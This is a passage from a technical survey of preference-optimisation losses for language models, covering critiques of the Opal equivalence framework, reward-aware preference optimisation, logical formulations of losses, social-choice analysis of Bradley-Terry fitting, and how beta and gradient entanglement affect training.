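The central theorem states that two reducible methods are equivalent, meaning that their margins always have the same sign, if and only if they have the same canonical form. The proof correctly shows that equal margins imply equal centred scores, but then applies this result to margins that share only their signs.

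SimPO without its target margin and ORPO's pairwise term are a counterexample. Opal assigns them the same hash, which by the theorem should mean that their scores are equal. But for two responses with average log-probabilities of −0.1 and −0.5, the centred scores at β = 1 are 0.20 and −0.20 for SimPO and 0.91 and −0.91 for ORPO. The two methods do rank responses in the same order, as the shared hash implies, because their margins always have the same sign.

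The theorem also fails for irreducible methods. WPO and DPO have the same order, so they should count as equivalent under Opal's own definition, yet Opal treats WPO's pair-dependent weight as a witness that they differ. The witness proves only that the weighted margins have different relative sizes. The same applies to the witness for GRPO, whose advantage gap varies with the group in size but not in sign.

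Even the canonical form is not unique, because multiplying Φ by 10 and dividing s(x) by 10 leaves every margin unchanged. The 2025 version noted this freedom of scale, but the later uniqueness proof omits the weight.

#### Links

Opal states a lemma that a strictly monotone link g keeps or reverses every sign, but this also requires g(0) = 0. Even DPO violates this condition, because the canonical form includes the loss curve in the link. DPO's link is therefore −log σ(Δ), which is positive at every margin Δ.

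IPO and SLiC both pass the practical recipe, although IPO's squared loss and SLiC's hinge are not strictly monotone and so should fail the condition on links. They pass because the recipe checks only the conditions on scores and weights.

The proof of the canonical form also moves every Add before every Link but only shows how to swap Add with Reweight. Swapping Add with Link can change the result. With a margin of 0.5, an Add of −0.3 and a cube as the link, adding first gives 0.2³ = 0.008, while cubing first gives 0.125 − 0.3 = −0.175.

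#### Loss curves and gradients

The theorem's proof defines equivalence by the score Φ alone. By that definition, IPO and DPO are equivalent because both use the same log-ratios. But Opal's hash also includes the loss curve, so DPO, IPO and SLiC get three different hashes, although Tang and colleagues treat them as members of one family. The count of 14 forms therefore depends on including the loss curve, which is not part of the proof's definition of equivalence.

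This affects the further claim that objectives with the same canonical form have gradients of the same sign and the same stationary points. If "the same form" includes the loss curve, the claim is trivial because the losses are identical. If it means only the same score, as the proof assumes, the claim is false even for strictly monotone curves.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a to b and the current margin is 0.3. The expected logistic loss has a slope of σ(0.3) − 0.6 = −0.03, so training raises the margin. The expected exponential loss has a slope of 0.4·exp(0.3) − 0.6·exp(−0.3) = 0.10, so training lowers it. The error in the proof is the assumption that the gradient's direction depends only on which margins are positive.

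Gaikwad warns that equivalent methods can train differently because their gradients differ in size. But the preprint also claims that equivalent methods share a global optimum, which DPO and IPO do not.

#### What survives

If someone has entered both formulas correctly, Opal's canonical forms still support some conclusions about each of the four relations:

| Relation | Do matching forms prove it? | Do different forms rule it out? |
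|---|---|---|
| identical loss | yes, if the weights, loss curve and data match too | no, since adding a constant to a loss changes its form |
| same margin | yes, if the weights match too | yes, if the centred scores still differ after multiplying by the weights |
| same order | yes, if the weights are positive | no, as SimPO without its target and ORPO's pairwise term show |
| same optimum | only if the losses are identical | no, since some ODPO offsets have the same effect on the optimum as a smaller β |

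Here, "margin" means the value before the link function is applied. These conclusions do not cover terms outside the pairwise loss, such as the supervised terms in ORPO and CPO.

### Reward-aware preference optimisation

Another approach is to compare the margins that the losses target. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write a preference loss as a distance between DPO's margin Δ and a target gap, η(r\*(y₁) − r\*(y₂)), where r\* is a known reward and η sets its scale. The framework, RPO, grew out of a method that NVIDIA used to train Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct.

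RPO uses two distances. One is half the squared difference. The other turns both numbers into probabilities with the logistic function and takes the KL divergence between them. If the target gap corresponds to a probability q, this distance is

q log(q/σ(Δ)) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/σ(−Δ))

As the target grows without limit, q approaches 1 and the distance becomes −log σ(Δ), which is DPO's loss. Sun and colleagues recover several methods in this way:

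| Method | Distance | Target gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | infinite |
| conservative DPO, 10% wrong labels | KL | 2.20 |
| IPO | squared | ½, on Azar and colleagues' scale |
| Distill DPO | squared | the gap in a reward model's scores |

The infinite target explains why DPO's margins grow without limit on unanimous labels, while those of the other three methods do not.

#### Losses with a common target

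RPO can show that two different losses have the same optimum, which Opal cannot do. The squared and KL distances are both zero only when Δ equals the target. If the targets come from a reward model, the policy proportional to π_ref · exp(ηr\*/β) meets them all. The squared and KL losses then share this optimum if the policy class contains it and the pairs link all the responses. It is also the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with reward ηr\*. Opal would treat the two losses as different because their curves differ.

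The result assumes that the targets are consistent with one another. Suppose the data contain a over b, b over c and a over c equally often, each with a target score gap of 2.20. No scores can meet all three targets, because the first two would put a ahead of c by 4.39. Minimising the squared distance gives a gap of 1.46 between neighbours, while minimising the KL distance gives 1.63. The two optimal policies rank the responses in the same order but assign them different probabilities.

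#### The connection to RLOO

RPO extends to groups of k responses. Its leave-one-out version subtracts the average implicit reward of the other responses from each response's implicit reward, does the same with the known rewards, and takes the squared distance between the two results. Sun and colleagues show that if the current policy generates the group and η = 1, the gradient matches the update of RLOO with a KL penalty, apart from a factor of k/(k − 1).

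Suppose a group of two responses has rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, and both implicit rewards are zero at the start of training. RLOO's advantages are then 0.40 and −0.40, and RPO's pushes are 0.80 and −0.80. Both pairs become zero once the implicit rewards differ by 0.4.

This connects a regression loss to a reinforcement learning algorithm that Opal classifies as irreducible. The two match in their updates rather than their losses, because the derivation does not differentiate through the sampling of responses.

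RPO also has gaps. Sun and colleagues list SimPO as a special case when SimPO's target margin is zero and the reference policy's log-probability is proportional to the response's length, but they acknowledge that no valid probability distribution behaves this way. Such a reference would also amount to a length penalty like R-DPO's, which cannot reproduce SimPO's division by length. Sun and colleagues also say that RPO does not cover PPO, because RPO scores whole responses and cannot assign credit to single tokens.

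#### Training with each distance

Sun and colleagues compared the two distances experimentally. They treated a 340-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true measure of quality when labelling the training data and evaluating the results. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on demonstrations, then trained each model with each distance on a fixed dataset of response pairs.

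The 8-billion-parameter model beat its starting point on 69.1% of test prompts when trained with the KL distance and 63.3% with the squared distance. The 70-billion-parameter model, trained only once per setting, did so on 78.7% and 72.1%. The losses are built around the same rewards, so sharing a population optimum evidently did not make the trained models equally good. However, the hyperparameters were tuned separately for each loss, so the final targets may have differed in scale.

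With responses generated during training, the KL distance had a win rate of 85.7% on the larger model, compared with 78.5% for the squared distance, which is equivalent to RLOO. On the smaller model, the win rates were almost equal, at 78.6% for the KL distance and 77.9% for the squared distance.

### Losses as logical formulas

*Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) offers another way to compare losses, by expressing them in logic. It treats "this response is a valid output" as a statement that is true with the probability the model gives the response. A preference loss then corresponds to a rule about which combinations of true and false statements count for the preferred response and which count against it. The margin is the logarithm of a ratio, the total probability of the combinations that count for the preferred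 response divided by the total probability of those that count against it.

Suppose the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.5 and the dispreferred one 0.2. The table treats the two statements as independent and includes unCPO, a new loss that Richardson and colleagues derived by removing a constraint from CPO:

| Preferred valid? | Dispreferred valid? | Probability | CPO | ORPO | unCPO |
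|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.1 | both | ignored | for |
| yes | no | 0.4 | for | for | for |
| no | yes | 0.1 | against | against | against |
| no | no | 0.4 | ignored | ignored | for |
| Margin | | | log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 | log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 | log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 |

All three losses share the core rule that if the dispreferred response is valid, the preferred one must be too. They differ in which rows they ignore or count twice. CPO requires at least one response to be valid, and ORPO requires exactly one. Richardson and colleagues give an algorithm that translates a loss's formula into such a rule, and prove that the rule compiles back into exactly the same loss.

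With DPO's reference policy included, a loss involves four statements, and there are 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible rules. One could define all of these variants without changing the loss curve, though many would be useless.

#### Inequalities between losses

This approach can prove that one loss is never smaller than another, whatever the model or dataset. The proof works when every row that counts for the preferred response under the first loss also counts for it under the second, and every row that counts against it under the second also counts against it under the first. This condition is met with CPO or ORPO as the first loss and unCPO as the second, so a low CPO or ORPO loss guarantees a low unCPO loss. With the logistic curve at β = 1, the losses in the example are 0.336 for CPO, 0.223 for ORPO and 0.105 for unCPO.

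Opal has no counterpart to this result because it checks only whether two forms match. The inequality requires a loss curve that never rises as the margin increases. With a squared curve and a target of 1, CPO's loss in the example would be 0.007 and unCPO's would be 1.43.

CPO and ORPO do not meet the condition in either direction, because which loss is larger depends on the model. If the two probabilities are swapped, so the preferred response has probability 0.2 and the dispreferred one 0.5, CPO's loss is 1.25 and ORPO's is 1.61.

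We can also infer little about rankings from an inequality between losses. In the swapped example, the model favours the wrong response, so CPO and ORPO have negative margins. But unCPO's margin is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, which is positive because unCPO also counts it as a success when neither response is valid. Whole responses have tiny probabilities, so that case accounts for nearly all the probability. In the South African example, the Zuma answer has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so unCPO's loss is close to zero however unlikely the Ramaphosa answer is.

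Richardson and colleagues also used the rules to search for better losses and tested four new ones on a model with half a billion parameters. The best won 52.0% of comparisons with CPO, while unCPO won 46.0%. Results varied by type of prompt, with one of the new losses winning 57.9% on one set of prompts and 34.7% on another.

#### What the logic leaves out

The translation leaves out the loss curve, β, length normalisation and any supervised term. DPO and IPO therefore have the same rule with different curves, as do CPO and SLiC. This is clearer than Opal's treatment, where the curve is part of the hash but not of the definition of equivalence. Two methods with equivalent rules have identical losses only if they also match in everything the translation leaves out.

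Like Zhao and colleagues, Richardson and colleagues treat SimPO's target margin as a hypothetical reference policy, and this lets them give SimPO the same logical structure as DPO. That structure leaves out two differences: SimPO divides log-probabilities by length, and its reference policy is not the one DPO uses. As a result, SimPO and DPO can rank two responses in opposite orders even where the hypothetical policy exists.

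## When annotators disagree, the loss decides the ranking

For a single pair, minimising any of the six losses that Tang and colleagues compared gives the higher score to the response that most annotators prefer. With three or more responses, there may be no set of scores that gives every pair its best margin. The losses then trade off the pairs' margins differently, so they can produce different rankings.

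Suppose annotators compare three responses, a, b and c, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. They prefer a to b 55% of the time, a to c 55% and b to c 95%. Consistent annotators can produce these rates if 50% of them rank the responses a, b, c, 45% rank them b, c, a, and 5% rank them a, c, b. A majority prefers a to each of the others, which makes a the Condorcet winner. But a is also divisive, since 45% of annotators put it last and only 5% put b last.

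Under the squared loss with a target of 1, the best margins (2p − 1) are 0.1 for a over b, 0.1 for a over c and 0.9 for b over c. No scores produce all three, because the first and third imply a margin of 1.0 for a over c, not 0.1. The scores that minimise the loss are therefore the least-squares fit to these margins. If the scores sum to zero, each response's score is the sum of its best margins against the other two, divided by three. This gives (0.1 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.07 for a, (−0.1 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.27 for b and (−0.1 − 0.9)/3 ≈ −0.33 for c, so b ranks first.

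For the hinge loss with a target of 1, the total expected loss is

3 − 0.2(s_a − s_c) − 0.8(s_b − s_c)

as long as every margin lies between −1 and 1. It falls until a and b are both 1 above c, where they tie. Raising a further would gain 0.1 per unit on its comparisons with b and lose 0.45 on its comparisons with c.

| | a | b | c | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | a |
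| Average win rate | 55% | 70% | 25% | b |
| Squared loss | 0.07 | 0.27 | −0.33 | b |
| Logistic loss | 0.15 | 0.59 | −0.74 | b |
| Hinge loss | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 | a and b tie |

### Why the logistic loss ranks by win rate

Let p_ij be the probability that annotators prefer response i to response j, and s_i the score of response i. With equal numbers of comparisons, the derivative of the expected logistic loss with respect to s_i is proportional to

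Σ_{j≠i} (σ(s_i − s_j) − p_ij)

At the minimum this is zero, so each response's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. In the example, the model predicts that a beats b 39% of the time and c 71% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, since the actual rate is 55% in each case, but the predicted and actual rates both add up to 1.10.

Now add σ(0) = ½ to both sides, as if each response also met itself. The condition becomes

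F(s_i) = ½ + Σ_{j≠i} p_ij, where F(t) = Σ_j σ(t − s_j)

F is strictly increasing and is the same function for every response, so a response has a higher score exactly when it has a higher total win rate. Ranking by total win rate is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof and traces its first-order condition to Ernst Zermelo, whose work predates Bradley and Terry's.

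The argument assumes that every response has its own free score and that the minimum is finite. Under DPO the scores are implicit rewards, so the response with the highest win rate gains the most probability relative to the reference policy.

The squared loss also ranks by win rate, because its fitted scores are a linear function of the win rates. The exponential loss can give a different ranking. Suppose annotators prefer a to b 60% of the time, a to c 60% and b to c 79%. The logistic loss ranks a first because a has the higher average win rate (60% against 59.5% for b), but the exponential loss gives b a fitted score about 0.004 higher than a's.

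Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before training. The logistic loss then ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which is the Copeland rule. Under this rule, response a comes first.

### Which pairs the dataset contains

If annotators compare some pairs more often than others, each term in the first-order condition is multiplied by the number of comparisons for its pair. Suppose the annotators' preferences stay the same, but they compare a with b w times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. Under both the logistic and the squared loss, a and b tie at w = 4, and a comes first for any larger w. At w = 10, a is ahead by 0.12 under the logistic loss. Under the hinge loss, a and b stay tied until w = 4.5, after which a is ahead by 1.

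Adding or removing responses has similar effects. Without c, a comes first because 55% of annotators prefer it to b. Now suppose c stays and the dataset gains seven paraphrases of b. Annotators judge each paraphrase against a and c exactly as they judge b, and split evenly when comparing the versions of b with one another. The average win rate of a stays at 55%, but that of each version of b falls from 70% to 54.4%, so a comes first.

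Language models often produce many versions of one answer, so a dataset's composition partly reflects how developers sampled it. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others. The weights depend on the chosen measure of similarity.

### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the Borda result for hidden context. They use this term for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator applied. Their proof adds a small penalty on squared scores to ensure a finite minimum even when labels are unanimous.

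They contrast the Borda count with average utility. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot asks students whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 for 80% of students and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 1.2, but 80% of students prefer an answer without it, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher. They prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, because comparisons do not record how much each person cares.

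Borda also rewards strategic answers, as they note. In the three-response example, if the 50% of annotators who rank the responses a, b, c claimed to prefer c to b, the average win rate of b would fall from 70% to 45%, and their favourite, a, would come first.

Their experiments used Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response. The model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher on 25.1% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels and 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness labels.

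Their own method learns a distribution of scores for each response. Ranking responses by a low quantile reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The results show that mixing criteria matters, but they don't directly test the Borda theorem, since each conversation in this dataset has only two responses.

### Axioms that Bradley-Terry fitting violates

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, judges voting rules by axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

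- **Pareto optimality.** If every annotator prefers one response to another, its reward must be higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can represent it, the rewards must produce that ranking.

With free scores and equal sampling, Bradley-Terry fitting satisfies the first axiom if each annotator has a consistent ranking. If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response does at least as well against every third response, so its total win rate is higher. The fit violates the second axiom in the three-response example, where the majority ranking is a, b, c.

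Ge and colleagues prove that both axioms fail when the reward is a linear function of fixed features. Their theorem covers the logistic, exponential, hinge and squared losses. The proof uses six responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that four are enough. The following case has that structure. Two thirds of annotators weight the two features by 1 and 3, and one third by −1 and 0:

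| Response | Features | Two thirds of annotators | One third | Fitted logistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| b | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Every annotator prefers c′ to c, but the fitted reward is higher for c. The two responses have almost the same features, so misranking them barely increases the loss. The comparisons with a and b, on which annotators disagree, determine the feature weights (about 0.34 and 0.19), and those weights happen to put c′ below c.

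Ge and colleagues' proof gives the first group weights of 1 and 1, which would rank c above its copy. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the proof contains an incorrect value, and that the theorem still holds once it is corrected.

Counting only majority choices restores majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule based on majority choices alone can guarantee Pareto optimality. They propose a rule that satisfies both. It fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the responses that a linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins.

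Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible rewards can still violate Pareto optimality, whether they are polynomials of any fixed degree or neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Changing the data works better. Under suitable assumptions, linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the compared responses are always equally far apart, though majority consistency can still fail.

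Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a separate correction to each response's linear reward and minimise the total size of the corrections. New responses have no such corrections, so a second version also penalises the linear part for every comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, this linear reward violated the axioms 16% less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model. All these results assume fixed features or small networks, but developers often train a reward model's features along with its output layer.

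### *Differential Voting*

In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) try to choose the voting rule first and derive the loss from it. One of their targets is the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest comparisons and so minimises the share of misranked pairs. In the three-response example, the rule picks a, b, c, which contradicts 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.95 labels for every three comparisons, while b, a, c contradicts 1.05.

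Their Soft Kemeny loss for a labelled pair is σ(−Δ/T), where T is a temperature. They prove that the expected loss approaches the share of misranked comparisons as T approaches zero. If the minimising scores converge to a ranking without ties, that ranking is the best the model can represent under Kemeny's rule. When scores are unrestricted, however, dividing by T only rescales them, so lowering T cannot change which ranking is optimal under the loss.

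The Soft Copeland loss is meant to count majority wins. With y = 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and −1 otherwise, it is

−y · s(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ², where s(Δ) = tanh(κ(σ(Δ/T) − ½))

The function s levels off at large margins, and the second term keeps the margins finite. An and colleagues prove that the best margin for a single pair has the same sign as the majority preference, which the logistic loss also guarantees. They also prove that, for fixed scores, the average of s over a response's opponents approaches the response's wins minus its losses. But the model's own scores determine these wins, so the result does not show that minimising the loss recovers the annotators' Copeland ranking.

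The ranking that the loss recovers depends on λ. If λ is large, the margins stay small, so s is nearly linear and the loss behaves like a squared loss. In the three-response example, b then comes first. If λ is small, the margins grow until s is close to 1 or −1, and a comes first. The loss then adds up the sizes of the majorities that a ranking respects, which is Kemeny's criterion.

With a fourth response, d, the two rules can give different rankings. Suppose 51% prefer a to b and 51% prefer a to c, while 70% hold each of the preferences b over c, b over d, c over d and d over a. Copeland ranks a joint first with b, since each wins two contests. Kemeny ranks the responses b, c, d, a, and Soft Copeland with a small λ agrees with Kemeny.

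An and colleagues also label the logistic, exponential and hinge losses "Borda-like". The label is accurate for the logistic loss with free scores and equal sampling. But the hinge loss ties a and b in the three-response example, even though b has a much higher win rate, and the exponential loss can reverse a narrow Borda lead.

Their experiments used simulated preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, and each alternative had its own free score. They report that Soft Copeland usually found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable, and that Soft Kemeny came closer to Kemeny's ranking than the logistic loss did. This fits the analysis above, because Copeland and Kemeny agree whenever majority preferences contain no cycle.

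They also report that the logistic loss stayed far from Kemeny's ranking when the preferences came from a single set of utilities. This is surprising because Borda and Kemeny give the same order if win probabilities rise with the utility gap. The experiments did not include a language model.

### Cyclic preferences and the Nash objective

If a majority prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, no scores can represent these preferences, because s_a > s_b > s_c > s_a is impossible. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) shows how such a cycle can arise even when each annotator's preferences are consistent. Suppose 45% rank the responses a, b, c, 30% rank them b, c, a, and 25% rank them c, a, b. Then 70% prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c, and 55% prefer c to a.

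When all three pairs are sampled equally often, the logistic loss ranks these responses a, b, c, in order of their win rates of 57.5%, 52.5% and 40%. If the dataset lacks one of the pairs, a score can fit the other two exactly. Leaving out the pair (a, c) puts a first, leaving out (a, b) puts b first, and leaving out (b, c) puts c first.

A general preference model, which predicts the preference from both responses together, avoids this restriction. It has no single score to maximise, so training needs another aim. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

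max over π, min over π′: P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that annotators prefer a response from π to one from π′. Without the KL terms, the solution for the cycle is a policy that produces a 50% of the time, b 10% and c 40%. This policy wins half its comparisons with each of the three responses, so no opponent can beat it on average. It produces c four times as often as b, although c has the lowest win rate, because c is the only response that beats a.

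If there is a Condorcet winner, the Nash policy without KL terms always produces it. In the first example the winner is *a*, whereas maximising the logistic reward without a KL penalty would produce *b*. The two objectives can therefore differ even without a cycle.

#### When the two aims coincide

The KL terms change this comparison. For a fixed opponent, the objective is ordinary KL-penalised reward maximisation, and a response's reward is its win rate against that opponent. At the equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, so

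π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

IPO has the same form, but uses win rates against the policy that generated the dataset. When τ is large, the Nash policy stays close to the reference policy and favours responses that have a high win rate against the reference policy, which is again a Borda ranking. In the first example, a has a higher win rate than b against the current policy only if that policy produces c less than one ninth of the time. With a uniform reference policy, the Nash policy therefore favours b when τ is above about 0.18 and a when τ is below that value.

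The Nash objective is equivalent to maximising a score when preference probabilities are themselves differences of scores:

P(y ≻ y′) = ½ + u(y) − u(y′)

If annotators prefer y to y′ with probability 1/2 + u(y) − u(y′), then P(π ≻ π′) splits into a part that depends only on π and a part that depends only on π′, so each policy maximises its average u under the KL penalty. Such a u always exists when there are two responses, but with three or more, Bradley-Terry preferences generally do not have this form. For example, if annotators prefer a to b 60% of the time and b to c 70% of the time, the formula gives 80% for a over c, while Bradley-Terry gives 78%. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, the Nash objective and RLHF still rank responses in the same order by the ratio of their new probability to their probability under the reference policy, but the ratios themselves generally differ.

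Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues that favours the Nash objective when annotators have different utilities. The result concerns the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the chosen policy. If each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by η, the worst-case ratio for the Borda winner is at least about η when η is large. No rule can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, and the Nash policy achieves this limit. The comparison assumes no KL penalty.

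Mixing several responses may be undesirable when users need consistent answers. Pásztor and colleagues therefore let one policy answer first and a second policy respond after seeing that answer. In the cycle, the first policy always chooses a, because a loses to its strongest rival only 55% of the time, while b and c lose to theirs 70% and 75% of the time.

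## Why losses with the same ranking train differently

Two losses can share an order, or even an optimum, and still produce different policies, because developers train on finite data and usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum. In reward-aware preference optimisation, for example, the squared and KL distances are both lowest when every margin equals its target. But at the start of training, when all margins are zero, the squared distance pushes a pair with a target of 5 ten times as hard as a pair with a target of 0.5, while the KL distance pushes it four times as hard. If training stops early, progress on each pair will differ between the two losses.

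### β as a step size and a preference scale

Multiplying a loss by a constant does not move its minimum, but it changes the size of every gradient. DPO's β has a similar effect, on top of changing the optimum. As before, let ρ be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one, so that DPO's loss is −log σ(βρ). Its slope with respect to ρ is

−β · σ(−βρ)

At the start of training ρ is zero and the slope is −β/2, so raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the slope from −0.05 to −0.25 and makes the first gradient five times as large. The larger β also makes the loss level off sooner. The factor σ(−βρ) falls to 0.1 at ρ = 4.4 when β is 0.5, but only at ρ = 22 when β is 0.1. Once ρ exceeds about 5, the smaller β gives the larger gradient.

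*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) separates the two roles of β. The preference scale sets how large ρ must be for the model to predict a given preference probability. For example, a 73% preference probability requires ρ = 10 at β = 0.1 and ρ = 2 at β = 0.5. β also multiplies the gradient, so it acts like a learning rate.

A common reading of β is that smaller values let the policy move further from the reference policy. Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with the same learning rate throughout, and trained only small added matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights. The first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. The following results come from each run's best epoch on validation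 data:

| β | KL divergence per token | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

The policy moved furthest at an intermediate β. Kruzhilov explains this by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once the size of the slope falls below some threshold τ, which depends on the noise in the gradients, the learning rate and the length of the run. Setting β · σ(−βρ) equal to τ gives

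ρ = log(β/τ − 1)/β

If β is below 2τ, the slope is under the threshold from the start and the policy barely moves. The predicted value peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines. With τ ≈ 0.0006, the formula fits the shape of the results well, but the measured averages are only about a third of the predicted values. The estimate of τ also comes from the same runs, so the fit is not an independent test.

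The loss depends only on the product βρ, so it can be the same despite these differences. A policy with ρ = 100 at β = 0.01 has the same loss, 0.313, as one with ρ = 50 at β = 0.02. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov compared β = 0.01 with β = 0.02 at half the learning rate. After six epochs the validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but the KL divergences per token were 0.81 and 0.28, and the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 48.6% and 62.4%. Developers therefore cannot choose β by comparing DPO losses.

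The proposed remedy divides DPO's loss by β and subtracts a constant:

(1/β) · log((1 + exp(−βρ))/2)

For a fixed β, the rescaled loss is identical to the original in the sense defined earlier, and its slope at ρ = 0 is −½ for every β. SGD takes the same steps with both losses if the learning rate for the rescaled loss is multiplied by β. In eight paired runs, Kruzhilov found no significant difference between the two on AlpacaEval 2. With an unchanged learning rate and β = 0.01, however, SGD's first steps would be 100 times as large with the rescaled loss.

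The two published scales for IPO have the same problem. The loss (βρ − 1)² has a starting slope of −2β. Azar and colleagues' version, (ρ − 1/β)², has the same minimum but a starting slope of −2/β. At β = 0.1, its initial gradient is 100 times as large, and lowering β further enlarges it while shrinking the gradient of the first version.

Most developers use adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so a constant factor in the loss cancels. The exception is when gradients are about as small as the constant Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Kruzhilov estimates that for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, this added constant halves the first updates at β ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2.

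Adam does not cancel β's effect on the relative weights of pairs. A pair with ρ = 10 has 54% of the weight of a pair with ρ = 0 when β = 0.1, but 1.3% when β = 0.5.

### How a margin can grow while both responses become less likely

In the South African example, the trained policy had log-ratios of 3 and −2. If they were −5 and −10 instead, ρ would still be 5 and DPO's loss at β = 0.1 would still be 0.474. But the policy would be about 150 times less likely than the reference policy to give the Ramaphosa answer, and other responses would have gained the probability mass that the two answers lost.

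Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement: the loss falls, but so does the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain it by looking at a single gradient step. Let L+ and L− be the log-probabilities of the two responses, and g+ and g− their gradients. For a small step on one pair with learning rate η,

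change in L+ ≈ C · (‖g+‖² − g+·g−)

change in L− ≈ C · (g+·g− − ‖g−‖²)

where C = ηβ · σ(−βρ). Subtracting the second line from the first gives C · ‖g+ − g−‖², so ρ never shrinks. But L+ falls whenever g+·g− is larger than ‖g+‖².

If g+ = (1, 0), g− = (2, 1) and C = 0.1, the gradients' squared lengths are 1 and 5, and g+·g− is 2. L+ therefore falls by 0.1 and L− falls by 0.3, which raises ρ by 0.2. If the two gradients were swapped, both responses would become more likely. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling "gradient entanglement".

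The loss curve affects only C. For a single pair, the logistic, exponential, hinge and squared losses therefore all push a given response's log-probability in the same direction whenever they raise the margin. A method has to weight the two gradients differently to change that direction. If it multiplies g+ by a and g− by b, then L+ rises when g+·g− < (a/b)‖g+‖², and L− falls when g+·g− < (b/a)‖g−‖². In the example, both happen only if a/b lies between 2 and 2.5. For SimPO, a/b is the length of the dispreferred response divided by that of the preferred one. A supervised term like CPO's increases a. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on summarisation data, both log-probabilities tended to fall under DPO and R-DPO, while the preferred response became more likely under methods with a supervised term.

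The gradients overlap most when the responses share text. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The correct response became more likely when the two responses were just "Positive." and "Negative." It became less likely when the word "sentiment" followed the label, and its probability fell further when both responses ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". According to their analysis, the label itself still gains probability, and the fall comes from the words after it, whose gradients nearly coincide because they are the same in both responses.

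#### Single-token responses

Razin and colleagues found displacement even with one-token responses. This seems to contradict a theorem by Yuan and colleagues, under which the preferred token gains probability in that case. But the theorem assumes that only the model's output layer changes. In real fine-tuning, the hidden state that feeds this layer changes too.

A language model computes each token's logit by multiplying the hidden state by that token's vector. Suppose these vectors lie on a line, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the positive direction, which raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers the other two. If the probabilities of "Never", "No" and "Yes" start at 5%, 85% and 10%, moving the hidden state by 2 changes them to 0.1%, 13% and 86%. ρ rises by 2, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

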